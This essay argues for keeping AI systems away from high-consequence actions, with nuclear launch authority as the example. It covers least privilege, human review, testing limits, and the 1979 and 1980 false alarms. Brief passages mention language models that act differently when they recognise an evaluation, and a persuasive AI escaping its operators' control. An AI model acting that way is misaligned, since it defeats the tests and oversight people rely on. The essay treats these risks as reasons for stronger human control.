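# Keeping AI away from high-consequence actions: choosing tasks that can be overseen, with nuclear command as the example

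## AI permissions and the nuclear chain of command

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a good deal of work that people used to do, from drafting documents to writing and running software. Many of them are built on a language model, a system trained to produce text. An AI agent is a language model that developers have also given tools for acting, such as the ability to run code or send messages. Nobody can yet show that an AI agent will behave as intended in every situation, but organisations want to use them anyway. One way to do so is to give them only tasks whose results people can check and correct, and to deny them any action that could cause a catastrophe. Launching nuclear weapons is the clearest example of such an action.

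This approach combines two restrictions that are easily confused. Task scope is the set of jobs that an organisation deploys a system to do. Action limits are the permissions that determine which actions the system can carry out, whatever it recommends. For example, a hospital system that suggests drug doses has a life-and-death task, but if it has no connection to the infusion pump, its action limits are tight, and a nurse has to act on a wrong dose before it can hurt anyone. A system that organises the hospital's files has a less critical task, but if it has permission to delete any record, it can do a lot of damage without anyone else acting.

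### Least privilege, and actions that nobody can undo

One of the eight design principles for computer security in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is least privilege: every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. In their example, an airline's reservation agents can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the full passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to a manager. Designers can make permissions as fine-grained as they like, and Saltzer and Schroeder treat permission to read a file as separate from permission to write to it.

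Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles matter here. "Fail-safe defaults" means starting from no access and granting it case by case, instead of starting from full access and listing exceptions. A mistake in granting access usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, while a mistake in listing exceptions lets something through that may go unnoticed. This reasoning seems even stronger for AI agents, since no designer can list in advance every harmful thing an agent might try. "Separation of privilege" means requiring two keys, held separately, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. Saltzer and Schroeder mention bank safe-deposit boxes and the American practice of firing a nuclear weapon only if two people both give the correct command.

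They were less enthusiastic about an easier option, recording a breach reliably instead of preventing it. This can work when the owner can repair the loss. An army that learns the enemy has read its battle plan can write another. By the same reasoning, an action is reversible if people who notice a mistake can restore the earlier state without unacceptable effort or loss. Many irreversible actions, such as sending a letter, are harmless, so irreversibility alone is not a reason for alarm. A high-consequence action is one where a single failure could cause very large, irreversible harm.

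Oversight ordinarily means people watching, checking and correcting what a system does. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, think regulators use the word too loosely, and they distinguish oversight from control. In their terms, control operates before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place either after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them and create incentives to avoid more. Oversight can help prevent failures only through control. An alarm that flags odd behaviour, for example, prevents nothing unless somebody who hears it can stop the machine. Reviewing an irreversible action afterwards can help with the next decision but cannot undo the action, so the protection has to come from control.

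Control requires either that designers define beforehand what the system may do or that a person judge each case as it arises. Predefined limits work well in narrow settings. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injector pumps, which run too fast for a person to supervise and whose limits engineers set in advance. This method depends on knowing the system and the situations it will meet, and it fails when the context changes or nobody has limited what the system can do.

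The usual alternative is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it can proceed. Manheim and Homewood accept that this can be effective, but they want a substantive argument in each case that it is. Some organisations include a person only as a formality, in a system that was not designed to give that person's judgment real weight, so the approval step changes nothing.

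### How an American launch order travels

Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state learns of a nuclear attack, orders the use of its own weapons and releases them. American officials usually call it nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a system built up piecemeal since the 1950s that now has more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, flying command posts and ordinary telephone lines. The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. Cortino and Murphy acknowledge that these two requirements are in tension.

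Launch authority is the power to give a valid order to use nuclear weapons. In the United States it belongs to the president alone, who does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). The Defense Department reaffirmed this in 2024, according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025). In India the authority lies with a political council under the prime minister, and in China with the Central Military Commission, according to sources collected in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026).

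Knight-Boyle reconstructs the American chain of command from public documents and interviews with former officials, including a former head of Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. Suppose another country launches missiles at the United States.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost immediately after launch. Ground stations process the data and pass it to the air-defence command NORAD in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Nebraska and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars at five sites, from Greenland to California, then look for the missile in mid-flight. The military wants both because they rely on different physical principles, so a fault that produces false satellite readings should not also produce false radar readings. But the radars pick up an intercontinental missile only about ten minutes after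 launch, and it can arrive in less than thirty.

Duty teams at NORAD and Strategic Command use the data to assess how confident they are that the attack is real. Some past warnings have been false. If confidence is high enough, officers convene an emergency conference. Normally, more senior people join in stages until someone decides that the president is needed. In a massive surprise attack, the officers would probably bring in the president immediately.

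Advisers then describe the situation and the options. When the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the officer in charge at the Pentagon centre opens a formal decision conference. The president can pick from the "black book", a set of strike options that planners and lawyers have worked through in advance. The president can also wait to see whether the missiles land, or ask Strategic Command to devise a new option, though there would be time only for a small strike. Experts estimate that the president has less than ten minutes from the first notification, so the president may have to choose before the radars have confirmed anything.

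To give an order, the president proves their identity with a code on a plastic card called the biscuit. The code does not unlock any weapons. The command centre converts the order into a message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that crews need. It could send this message within a minute. Launch crews take their own codes from locked safes and compare them with those in the message. They then unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the set time.

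A squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each, and any two crews can launch the missiles even if the other three refuse. This shows how much weight the designers gave to ensuring that a launch order is always carried out. Land-based missiles could launch two minutes after crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

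The checks in this chain test different things. The duty teams ask whether the attack is real. The officers at the command centre can ask whether the order makes sense and is lawful. The codes and paired keys then establish only that the order is authentic. Knight-Boyle points out that crews in underground bunkers have almost no information about why an order was issued and have to presume that it is legal. If a false warning leads to a presidential order, the order will pass every later check because it is genuine.

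Time matters as much as procedure. If the president called the command centre with no attack under way, the chain of command would be the same but there would be no deadline. The former officials expect that officers would then ask questions, summon advisers and refuse an illegal order. Knight-Boyle finds this plausible but notes that it relies on fallible people.

### AI tasks along the chain

AI systems could do some job at every point in the nuclear chain of command. The jobs differ in how long people have to check the output and whether they can still correct a mistake.

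| Point on the chain | A job for an AI system | Can people check it? | Can people undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | Summarise maintenance logs, predict which parts will fail | Yes, against the log and the part itself | Yes, by inspecting or repairing again |
| Planning | Draft targets and strike options | Yes, with time for military and legal review | Yes, until a president selects the plan |
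| Sensors | Filter satellite or radar data | Partly, against an independent sensor, within minutes | Until the order goes out |
| Warning assessment | Estimate whether an attack is real | Poorly, with minutes to trace the estimate back to the data | Until the order goes out |
| Advice | Summarise the situation, rank the options | Poorly, in under ten minutes | Until the order goes out |
| Transmission | Route the order to the forces | Crews can check the codes but not the reasons | Barely, with minutes or less |
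| Launch | Issue a valid order or release a weapon | Only before the act | No |

Permissions are easy to decide at the two ends of the table. At one end, a technician who doubts an AI's summary of the maintenance logs can read the logs, and the worst likely outcome is a wasted inspection or a missed fault that a later inspection catches. At the other end, the principle of least privilege rules out giving an AI the power to issue a launch order, since no supporting job requires it.

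The middle of the chain of command is harder, because limiting an AI system's actions does not solve the problem there. A system that estimates whether an attack is real may have permission only to display a number, yet a president who trusts that number can start a war because of it. The system would have stayed within its permissions, with a human formally in the loop. Restricting such a system means limiting its task scope, either by not asking for the estimate or by asking for it only in a form that the duty team can check in the minutes available.

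Using both satellites and radars protects against error because one can fail without the other. If a single AI system interprets the data from both, one flaw can corrupt both readings, so neither is an independent check on the other. In planning, reviewers have plenty of time, but an error they miss can stay in the black book for years and be discovered only when there is no time to review it.

The danger of having an AI system transmit launch orders depends almost entirely on its permissions. A system that carries a sealed message and holds none of the authentication codes can lose or delay an order, but it cannot forge one. Loss or delay is still serious for a force that must always respond. If the same system also holds the codes, perhaps to save a few seconds, it can in practice start a launch, even though its assigned task is unchanged and still looks clerical.

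American officers are interested in much of this list. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that a group of them at a 2025 Air Force conference discussed using AI to speed up decisions, deliver orders, process intelligence and manage maintenance. Officials insisted that people would remain in the loop or at least "on" it. Being "on" the loop usually means supervising a process that does not wait for approval, which is a weaker safeguard because it depends on the supervisor reacting in time.

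The Pentagon's strategy for connecting its command systems has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes AI as central to "make sense", where software organises and analyses incoming information to speed up a commander's decision. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). If the plan goes ahead as written, AI will be most useful to commanders at roughly the stage where its output is hardest to check.

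### What nuclear-armed states use AI for in 2026

Automation in this field dates back to at least the late 1950s, when the American SAGE network, one of the first computer networks, linked early-warning systems to the centres that directed interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles, as Cortino and Murphy recount. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI as integral to nuclear operations for decades, and predicts that modern machine learning will spread through NC3. Which kind of AI nuclear forces use, and at which step, therefore matters more than whether they use it at all.

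Public information in 2026 suggests that the United States is mostly using newer AI outside its nuclear forces. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear applications are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications, but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions, and it has used AI for intelligence and planning in recent operations in Iran. In March 2025 the head of Strategic Command told Congress what the command "will use" AI for and spoke of opportunities to bring it into nuclear systems, which suggests that it was not yet in place. Saalman quotes this testimony in a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the most detailed public account of AI in the nuclear forces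 of China, India and the United States.

Most of the American uses that Saalman lists are some distance from a launch decision:

- diagnostics for communications equipment, including NC3 terminals
- maintenance and planning for the B-52 bomber
- stockpile management, and the use of OpenAI's models at the national laboratories
- AI-piloted aircraft that could fly alongside nuclear-capable ones

The list needs careful reading because Saalman includes areas where AI "may have been" integrated as well as areas where it is being integrated, and some of the aircraft are conventional platforms whose only connection to nuclear forces is a supporting role.

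The Chinese entries come closer to the warning step, but the evidence is thinner. Saalman reports AI for decision making and situational awareness in radars, early-warning platforms and bombers, and AI guidance for the DF-26 missile. China publishes guiding principles for its nuclear forces but few specifics, and most of what outsiders know about the command structure comes from secondary sources. A November 2025 government paper mentions early warning, command and control and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is building. For India, Saalman finds signs of AI in the production of nuclear-capable missiles such as the Agni, but very little about command. A 2022 Indian defence ministry report on military AI covers command systems, autonomous weapons and many other topics but does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian envoys to the United Nations have declined to discuss the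 subject with Saalman.

The survey does not cover the six other states that have nuclear weapons. Even for its three countries, it relies heavily on technical journals, media reports and industry material, which are better evidence that a radar contains machine learning than of what an officer does with the result. The United States publishes by far the most, but it released no review of its nuclear posture in 2025. Washington and Beijing have both endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Saalman argues that unequal openness about NC3 makes it hard to tell at which stages of the decision that control would apply.

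## The theoretical case for limiting actions and choosing checkable tasks

Least privilege is a rule for granting permissions one at a time. It doesn't specify how well an AI system has to behave with the permissions it gets. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), described situations where good behaviour on average is enough. In *low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the average over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

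Suppose an AI system sorts a company's invoices, and a large supplier changes its invoice layout. The system starts misfiling that supplier's invoices, somebody notices, and the developers retrain it on the new ones. The company loses a few days' work, but nobody had to foresee the new layout. Christiano thinks low-stakes settings are easier in large part because developers can train a system on the decisions that actually arise, as they did here, instead of trying to anticipate the tricky ones.

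Christiano's formal version uses three quantities. T is the number of decisions the system makes in sequence. ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can matter, assuming the system behaves as intended afterwards. k is the lag, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain the system on what happened. The goal is for the total shortfall, compared with a system that always does what people intend, to grow no faster than ρ × k × √T. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many decisions raise this limit only tenfold, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians have proved bounds like this for training problems with a simple ("convex") shape, but neural networks do not have that shape, and his reasons for expecting something similar from them are informal.

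The bound is useful only if ρ × k is small, meaning that the system cannot do much damage before the developers retrain it. A decision to launch nuclear weapons violates this condition. The loss from one wrong launch, ρ, could be about as large as everything at stake, and later good behaviour cannot average it out. There is also no stream of outcomes to learn from, since no state has ever launched nuclear weapons in response to a warning.

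Even when stakes are low, retraining corrects a system only if somebody can tell its good decisions from its bad ones. Christiano chose to study the low-stakes case because it isolates that problem, which he calls finding a good objective. An organisation that does not fully trust its AI system therefore needs action limits to keep the damage from any one decision small, and a task scope made up of checkable tasks so that people can find the mistakes.

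### What makes a task easy to check

Five properties help people catch and correct an AI system's mistakes. A change to a company's software usually has all five, while a warning of nuclear attack has hardly any.

| Property | A change to a company's software | A verdict that missiles are on the way |
|---|---|---|
| People can reverse the result | Yes, by restoring the earlier version | Not after a launch |
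| It takes effect after a delay | Hours or days of testing before release | Minutes |
| A cheap, independent check exists | Automated tests, a second programmer | A second kind of sensor, which may report too late |
| People know the right answer in some cases | Yes, from thousands of past bugs | For false alarms, but not for real attacks |
| The work splits into steps | Yes, file by file | Partly, into detection, tracking and assessment |

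Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) illustrate the first property in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, by contrasting drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. For the third, they put mathematical proofs at one end of the scale, because a program can check a proof without anyone having to trust its author, and open-ended research at the other, because checking it takes a lot of skilled labour. They also note that rigorous monitoring of a high-consequence task can cost so much that giving the job to a person is cheaper.

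In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) turns a similar list into a rule for how much autonomy to give AI systems in software security, based on five criteria: consequence, reversibility, time pressure, verifiability and exposure to adversaries. He considers reversibility the most important because it limits the harm an error does. Under his rule, an AI system may remove duplicate security alerts without supervision. It may block a suspicious connection without asking if the block expires automatically and stays within limits people set beforehand. It needs a person's approval to change the code that controls logins.

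Ghanem does not discuss nuclear weapons, but his rule clearly limits AI to an advisory role in launch decisions, where the machine supplies information and a person decides. Under time pressure, the rule allows a machine to act without approval only if people can undo the action or check it independently, and they can do neither with a launch. Approving each action requires enough time for an informed review, which a president with less than ten minutes hardly has. The adversary criterion is also important here, because an enemy has a strong reason to feed a warning system false data.

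*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) proposes a stricter filter. It lists conditions that rule out an AI agent regardless of its other advantages, including unverifiable outcomes and irreversible or high-stakes actions. A language model that drafts text on request, but cannot plan and act across other systems, can still do part of the job.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that organisations can scrutinise operational goals much more easily than strategic ones. A delivery company soon learns whether a route was slow, but it may take years to learn whether entering a new market was wise. Companies also make few strategic decisions, so there is little data to train a system on. Chin and colleagues would let AI set operational goals, with checks, but limit it to analysis when the goal is strategic. The decision to go to war is highly strategic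 and very rare, so their argument would limit AI to analysis there too.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much work would pass such filters. The study used a language model to grade about 250,000 conversations with AI assistants by how irreversible the task was, how many people would see the result and how much harm a failure could do. Only 20% fell in the lowest tier, where the task was private and fully reversible, and 12% were high-stakes. An organisation that allowed only trivial tasks would therefore give up most of what people use AI for. But people in these conversations were asking for help, and in many cases they would still have to act on the answer themselves. Tight limits on the AI's actions can make even a fairly important task acceptable, if the person who acts on the answer can check it first.

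### Putting numbers on the trade-off

A simple formula combines these considerations:

net value = n × (v − p × m × L)

Here n is the number of actions and v is the value of each correct action. The error rate p is the chance that the system gets an action wrong, and the miss rate m is the chance that review fails to stop a given error. L is the loss from an error that gets through. The residual risk, the expected harm that remains after limits and review, is n × p × m × L.

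Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 code changes worth $200 each, or $2 million in total. It gets 1% of them wrong, reviewers miss 10% of the errors, and each missed error costs $5,000. Then about 100 changes contain errors and about 10 errors get through, for a loss of about $50,000. The net value is about $1.95 million.

These numbers are invented, but they could be far off without changing the decision. Without review, the loss would be $500,000, and the company would still come out $1.5 million ahead. The average missed error would have to cost $200,000 before the work stopped being worthwhile. The formula also shows how much review is worth. In this example, review prevents $450,000 of losses, or $45 per change, so a company that spends more than $45 to check each change spends more than it saves.

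Now suppose that an AI system assesses one serious attack warning a year, launches automatically if it concludes that the attack is real, and is wrong once in 10,000 warnings. Nobody reviews its conclusion, so m is 1. If a mistaken nuclear war would cause a loss of $10^15 (a thousand trillion dollars, or several years of the world's economic output), the expected loss is $100 billion a year.

Automatic launching would be justified only if it were worth more than that. Its supporters would cite deterrence and military speed, but the value of both is disputed. Adding an officer who catches nine out of ten false verdicts would reduce the expected loss to $10 billion a year. For the loss to fall to $1 million a year, p × m would have to be one in a billion.

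Although one can reasonably object to putting a price on nuclear war at all, the comparison does not depend much on the exact price. If the loss were a thousand times smaller, the automatic system would still have an expected cost of $100 million a year for a single action, while the code changes cost $5 each.

Nobody would observe the expected loss, also because the actual loss would be zero in almost every year. With one warning a year, a system that is wrong once in 10,000 warnings has a 99.5% chance of going fifty years without a mistake. A system that is wrong once in 100 warnings still has a 60% chance, and its operators could then point in good faith to a perfect fifty-year record. But with the code changes, a company would see about ten failures in every batch and could soon tell if the real number was fifty.

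### Three billion clean tests

If experience cannot show that a rarely used system is reliable enough, testing might, and we can calculate how much testing is needed. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. If it passes them all, the 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate that would produce such a run only 5% of the time, so we solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

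*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a death can conclude only that the death rate is probably below 1%. The rule works for more than about 30 cases. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes roughly 4.6, so 4.61 million clean tests support a failure rate of one in a million (*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, 2014). Running that many tests is feasible for small pieces of software.

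A company would need about 300 trials without an error to confirm that the error rate for the code changes is below 1%, and three billion to show that it is as low as one in a billion.

Engineers faced this problem before modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs as they appear does not make testing practical, because the last few bugs appear so rarely. For one program they examined, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken about 340,000 years. Their examples of life-critical software include the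 arming of nuclear warheads.

A warning system is easier to test than flight software because it seldom has to make a decision. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the same target. At that speed, a thousand computers could run three billion simulated warnings in under four days. So the number of tests required is not really what prevents anyone from certifying an automatic launch system.

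The tests must contain the same mix of situations that the system will meet in use, which is hard to achieve. Nobody has a set of real nuclear attacks to test with. The false alarms that matter most are ones that no designer has thought of, so they are missing from the simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make the general point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looking back on their 1993 paper about the limits of testing. Cheap computing has made very long test runs possible, and the main doubt is now whether the test equipment and the answer key are right.

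The assumption is even harder to justify for AI systems. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the possibility that developers have already adjusted a system to pass the test, which would make a clean run weaker evidence. Tomašev and colleagues cite studies in which advanced language models could tell when they were being evaluated, and behaved differently. If a system recognised its trials as tests, even three billion clean ones would be poor evidence of how it would behave in actual use.

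Mathematical proof can sometimes replace testing. Ghanem mentions seL4, a small operating-system core whose designers proved that its code does what its specification requires. But a proof is useful only if the specification is right, and nobody can specify mathematically which patterns of satellite data indicate a real attack. Proof could help with a narrower job, such as showing that a message-routing program never alters the messages it carries.

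Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options when no one can demonstrate the required reliability: deploy the system with limited confidence, decline to deploy it, or openly accept a less demanding requirement as a political decision about risk. They complain that industry instead tends to set impressive targets it cannot verify. A proposed British reactor design required a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands. This was a hundred times stricter than the figure for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier, although methods for checking such figures had not improved to match. For launch authority, the case for declining to deploy is strong, because relaxing the requirement means accepting something like the expected losses above.

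### When a human veto protects against error

The obvious remedy is to let a person veto the machine. Multiplying their error rates gives the rate at which actions go wrong only if the person's errors are independent of the machine's. In that case, if the machine is wrong once in 10,000 times and the person misses one error in 10,000, one action in a hundred million goes wrong.

Ghanem gives the exact correction, which comes from 1980s work on software reliability. The chance that an error escapes equals the average error rate times the average miss rate, plus the covariance between the two, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The covariance is positive whenever the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the reviewer.

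In the code-change example, suppose one change in ten is difficult. The system gets 9.1% of the difficult changes wrong and 0.1% of the easy ones, an average of 1%. The reviewer misses 55% of errors in difficult changes and 5% in easy ones, an average of 10%. Multiplying the averages gives one change in 1,000 with an error that gets through. But most of the errors are in the difficult changes, where the reviewer misses the most, so the true figure is about one in 200. The residual loss is around $250,000 instead of $50,000.

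So it matters how an organisation measures m. If it plants errors at random and counts how many the reviewer misses, it will get 10% in this example, but the formula should use the miss rate for errors the system itself makes, which is about 50%. Ghanem proposes measuring how dependent a checker is by dividing the second rate by the first. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and here it is about 5.

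The classic evidence on this question comes from software for launching missiles. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification would fail on different inputs. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million test cases, and two or more programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

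*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. At least two of them failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The overlap persisted across different companies' agents and different programming languages, and many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Letting three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A check that isn't fully independent is therefore worth having, as long as nobody assumes that the combined error rate is the product of the two separate rates.

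A person and a machine are probably less alike than two AI models. Ghanem expects the person's and the machine's errors to overlap less because the two learned in different ways from different material, but he treats this as something to measure in each case. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a breast-cancer screening study that found some overlap, in which the growths that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI.

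An officer reviewing an AI's attack warning is in a worse position than a radiologist, who can order another scan. If something unusual in the satellite data looks exactly like a missile launch, the machine and an officer looking at the same data can both mistake it for one. The officer's veto is most valuable when it draws on something the machine did not use, such as a separate radar or a judgment that an attack at that moment would make no political sense.

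Reviewers can also easily lose their independence. A reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming an opinion tends to adopt its assumptions, though experiments are needed to show how often this happens. Ghanem recommends that reviewers commit to a judgment first, that managers insert test errors to keep them alert, and that reviewers regularly practise without the machine. Committing to a judgment first takes time, so it suits reviewing target plans much better than assessing an incoming attack.

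Using a second AI model as the reviewer does not avoid the problem. Ghanem cites a study that found that different language models make more similar errors as they become more capable.

At very high levels of reliability, nobody can test whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, engineers could run them for a hundred years and most likely never see it happen. A launch system whose safety relies on one-in-a-billion figures for machine and officer combined would depend on a similar untestable assumption of independence.

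### Objections to restricting AI's work

Limiting what an AI system may do does not make it any less capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make this point on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* They heard senior people in the field suggest using a highly persuasive AI to talk the world's politicians into banning dangerous AI. The system would only talk, so it would need no robots or laboratories. But to persuade almost anyone of almost anything, it would need a detailed understanding of how people think and react. It could use the same abilities to pursue any other goal it had, including escaping its operators' control. They compare being surprised by this to training a system to drive red cars and being surprised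 that it can drive blue ones.

They also consider an AI that only writes mathematical proofs for a program to check. This looks much safer, but they know of no theorem whose proof would stop other developers from building something dangerous. In their view, people who propose such schemes misleadingly switch between imagining a narrow AI when discussing safety and a powerful one when discussing benefits.

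I think that they are right about the plans they discuss, and the point carries over to permissions in general.

A system that can only print text could still persuade a head of state, which is a high-consequence action, so a short list of permissions does not prove that a task is safe. But most jobs that organisations want done are much more modest. Summarising maintenance logs, for example, is useful and requires no superhuman abilities. The objection therefore shows that restriction is not a complete answer to superhuman AI, but it is a much weaker argument against restriction as a way of using less capable systems. It becomes stronger when an organisation uses its most capable general model for every job because that is convenient.

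A second objection is that an AI adviser can steer a decision without being allowed to act. Chin and colleagues warn that people in military command often defer to flawed AI recommendations, especially under severe time pressure or when it is unclear who has the authority to intervene. If a president always follows the system's advice, m in the formula is 1, and the expected loss is $100 billion a year, the same as with automatic launching.

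As with estimates of whether an attack is real, the remedy is to narrow the system's task. It could report which sensors detected what and when, without advising whether to retaliate. Chin and colleagues suggest something similar for strategic decisions generally, where AI would supply analysis but not propose the goals. This is only a partial remedy, because choosing which evidence to display also influences the reader.

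Small actions can also add up to a large harm, as Christiano himself pointed out. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. He thought AI could still cause enormous trouble there if people did not understand what it was doing. Things could go wrong "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which would look alarming.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes a more mundane version, pointing out that the number of undetected errors depends on volume as well as accuracy, and that reviewers check less carefully when errors are rare. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate in the code example from 1% to 0.1%, and reviewers relax until they miss half the errors instead of a tenth. The tenfold improvement then only halves the number of undetected errors per change. If the company also makes ten times as many changes, its total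 losses are five times as large.

Hiring more reviewers is a weak remedy if the volume of work keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the reviewing workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling that capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. His model is theoretical, and he designed it for places such as patent offices and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work. An organisation that runs its own AI systems can instead cap the volume at what its reviewers can handle, which is the better solution.

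The formula adds up losses as if each error did its harm separately, so it misses the danger of many errors doing harm at once. If one model writes 10,000 changes, it may put the same flaw into hundreds of them, and they may all fail on the same day. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought, so a fault at one of them could affect many businesses at once. Releasing changes in stages helps because the first failures appear while most systems are still running the old version. It also helps to count the whole batch as a single action when deciding whether the stakes are low.

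The last objection is that restraint leaves dangerous tasks to less careful actors. This is often a serious concern in ordinary commercial work. If a supplier refuses to let an agent move money unsupervised, the customer may find another supplier that allows it, and the refusal will have shifted the risk without reducing it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about a worldwide rule that permitted only proof-writing AI. If such a rule worked, it would be because governments enforced it on everyone. Restrictions of this sort must bind competitors as well.

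Launch authority is different, because copying a reckless rival still leaves the rival's weapons under machine control. If one state automates its launches and has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of starting a war by mistake, a second state that does the same roughly doubles the risk to both. The second state would need to show that automation deters attacks well enough to offset the added risk, and that it could not get the same deterrence from forces that survive a first strike and wait for a human order.

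## The historical record of false alarms and launch safeguards

No state has ever come under nuclear missile attack, but American, Soviet and Russian warning systems have falsely indicated several attacks, and officers had only minutes to work out whether each was real. These false alarms are the closest thing to a real-world test of whether a human veto can prevent a mistaken launch.

Most warnings are minor. After two alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), counts the conferences that American officers called to evaluate warnings in the eighteen months from the start of 1979. There were 3,703 routine conferences, 147 about detections that might have threatened North America, and four serious enough to bring in senior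 commanders. No alarm had ever reached the last stage, which brings in the president. Two of the four serious alarms were set off by real events, a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch. The other two began inside the warning system's own computers.

### Simulated missiles on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the air-defence command in Colorado, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the warning also appeared at Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon's main and alternate command centres, so it did not look like a local fault. But all four sites were displaying data from NORAD's computers, so the matching screens were not independent evidence of an attack.

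Officers contacted the radar sites, where nobody saw any missiles. Leaders also checked the raw data from the early-warning satellites, which showed no launches, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, reports that NORAD concluded that no attack was under way eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Ten fighters took off in response to the alarm, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard.

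According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated a Soviet attack, part of a test of NORAD's computers, somehow got onto the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion. The sensors exposed the error. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had been testing software on the same computers that handled real warnings. The government then spent $16 million on a separate test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

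Wright adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm that day, which made officers sceptical from the start. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the following month.

### A 46-cent chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to start their engines, because standing instructions required this on any indication of attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

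Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigation that every command post decided within minutes that the data were false. The satellites and the main radar for spotting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to each post as well as through NORAD, and the displays of the direct data were empty. The numbers did not follow the sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts saw different numbers.

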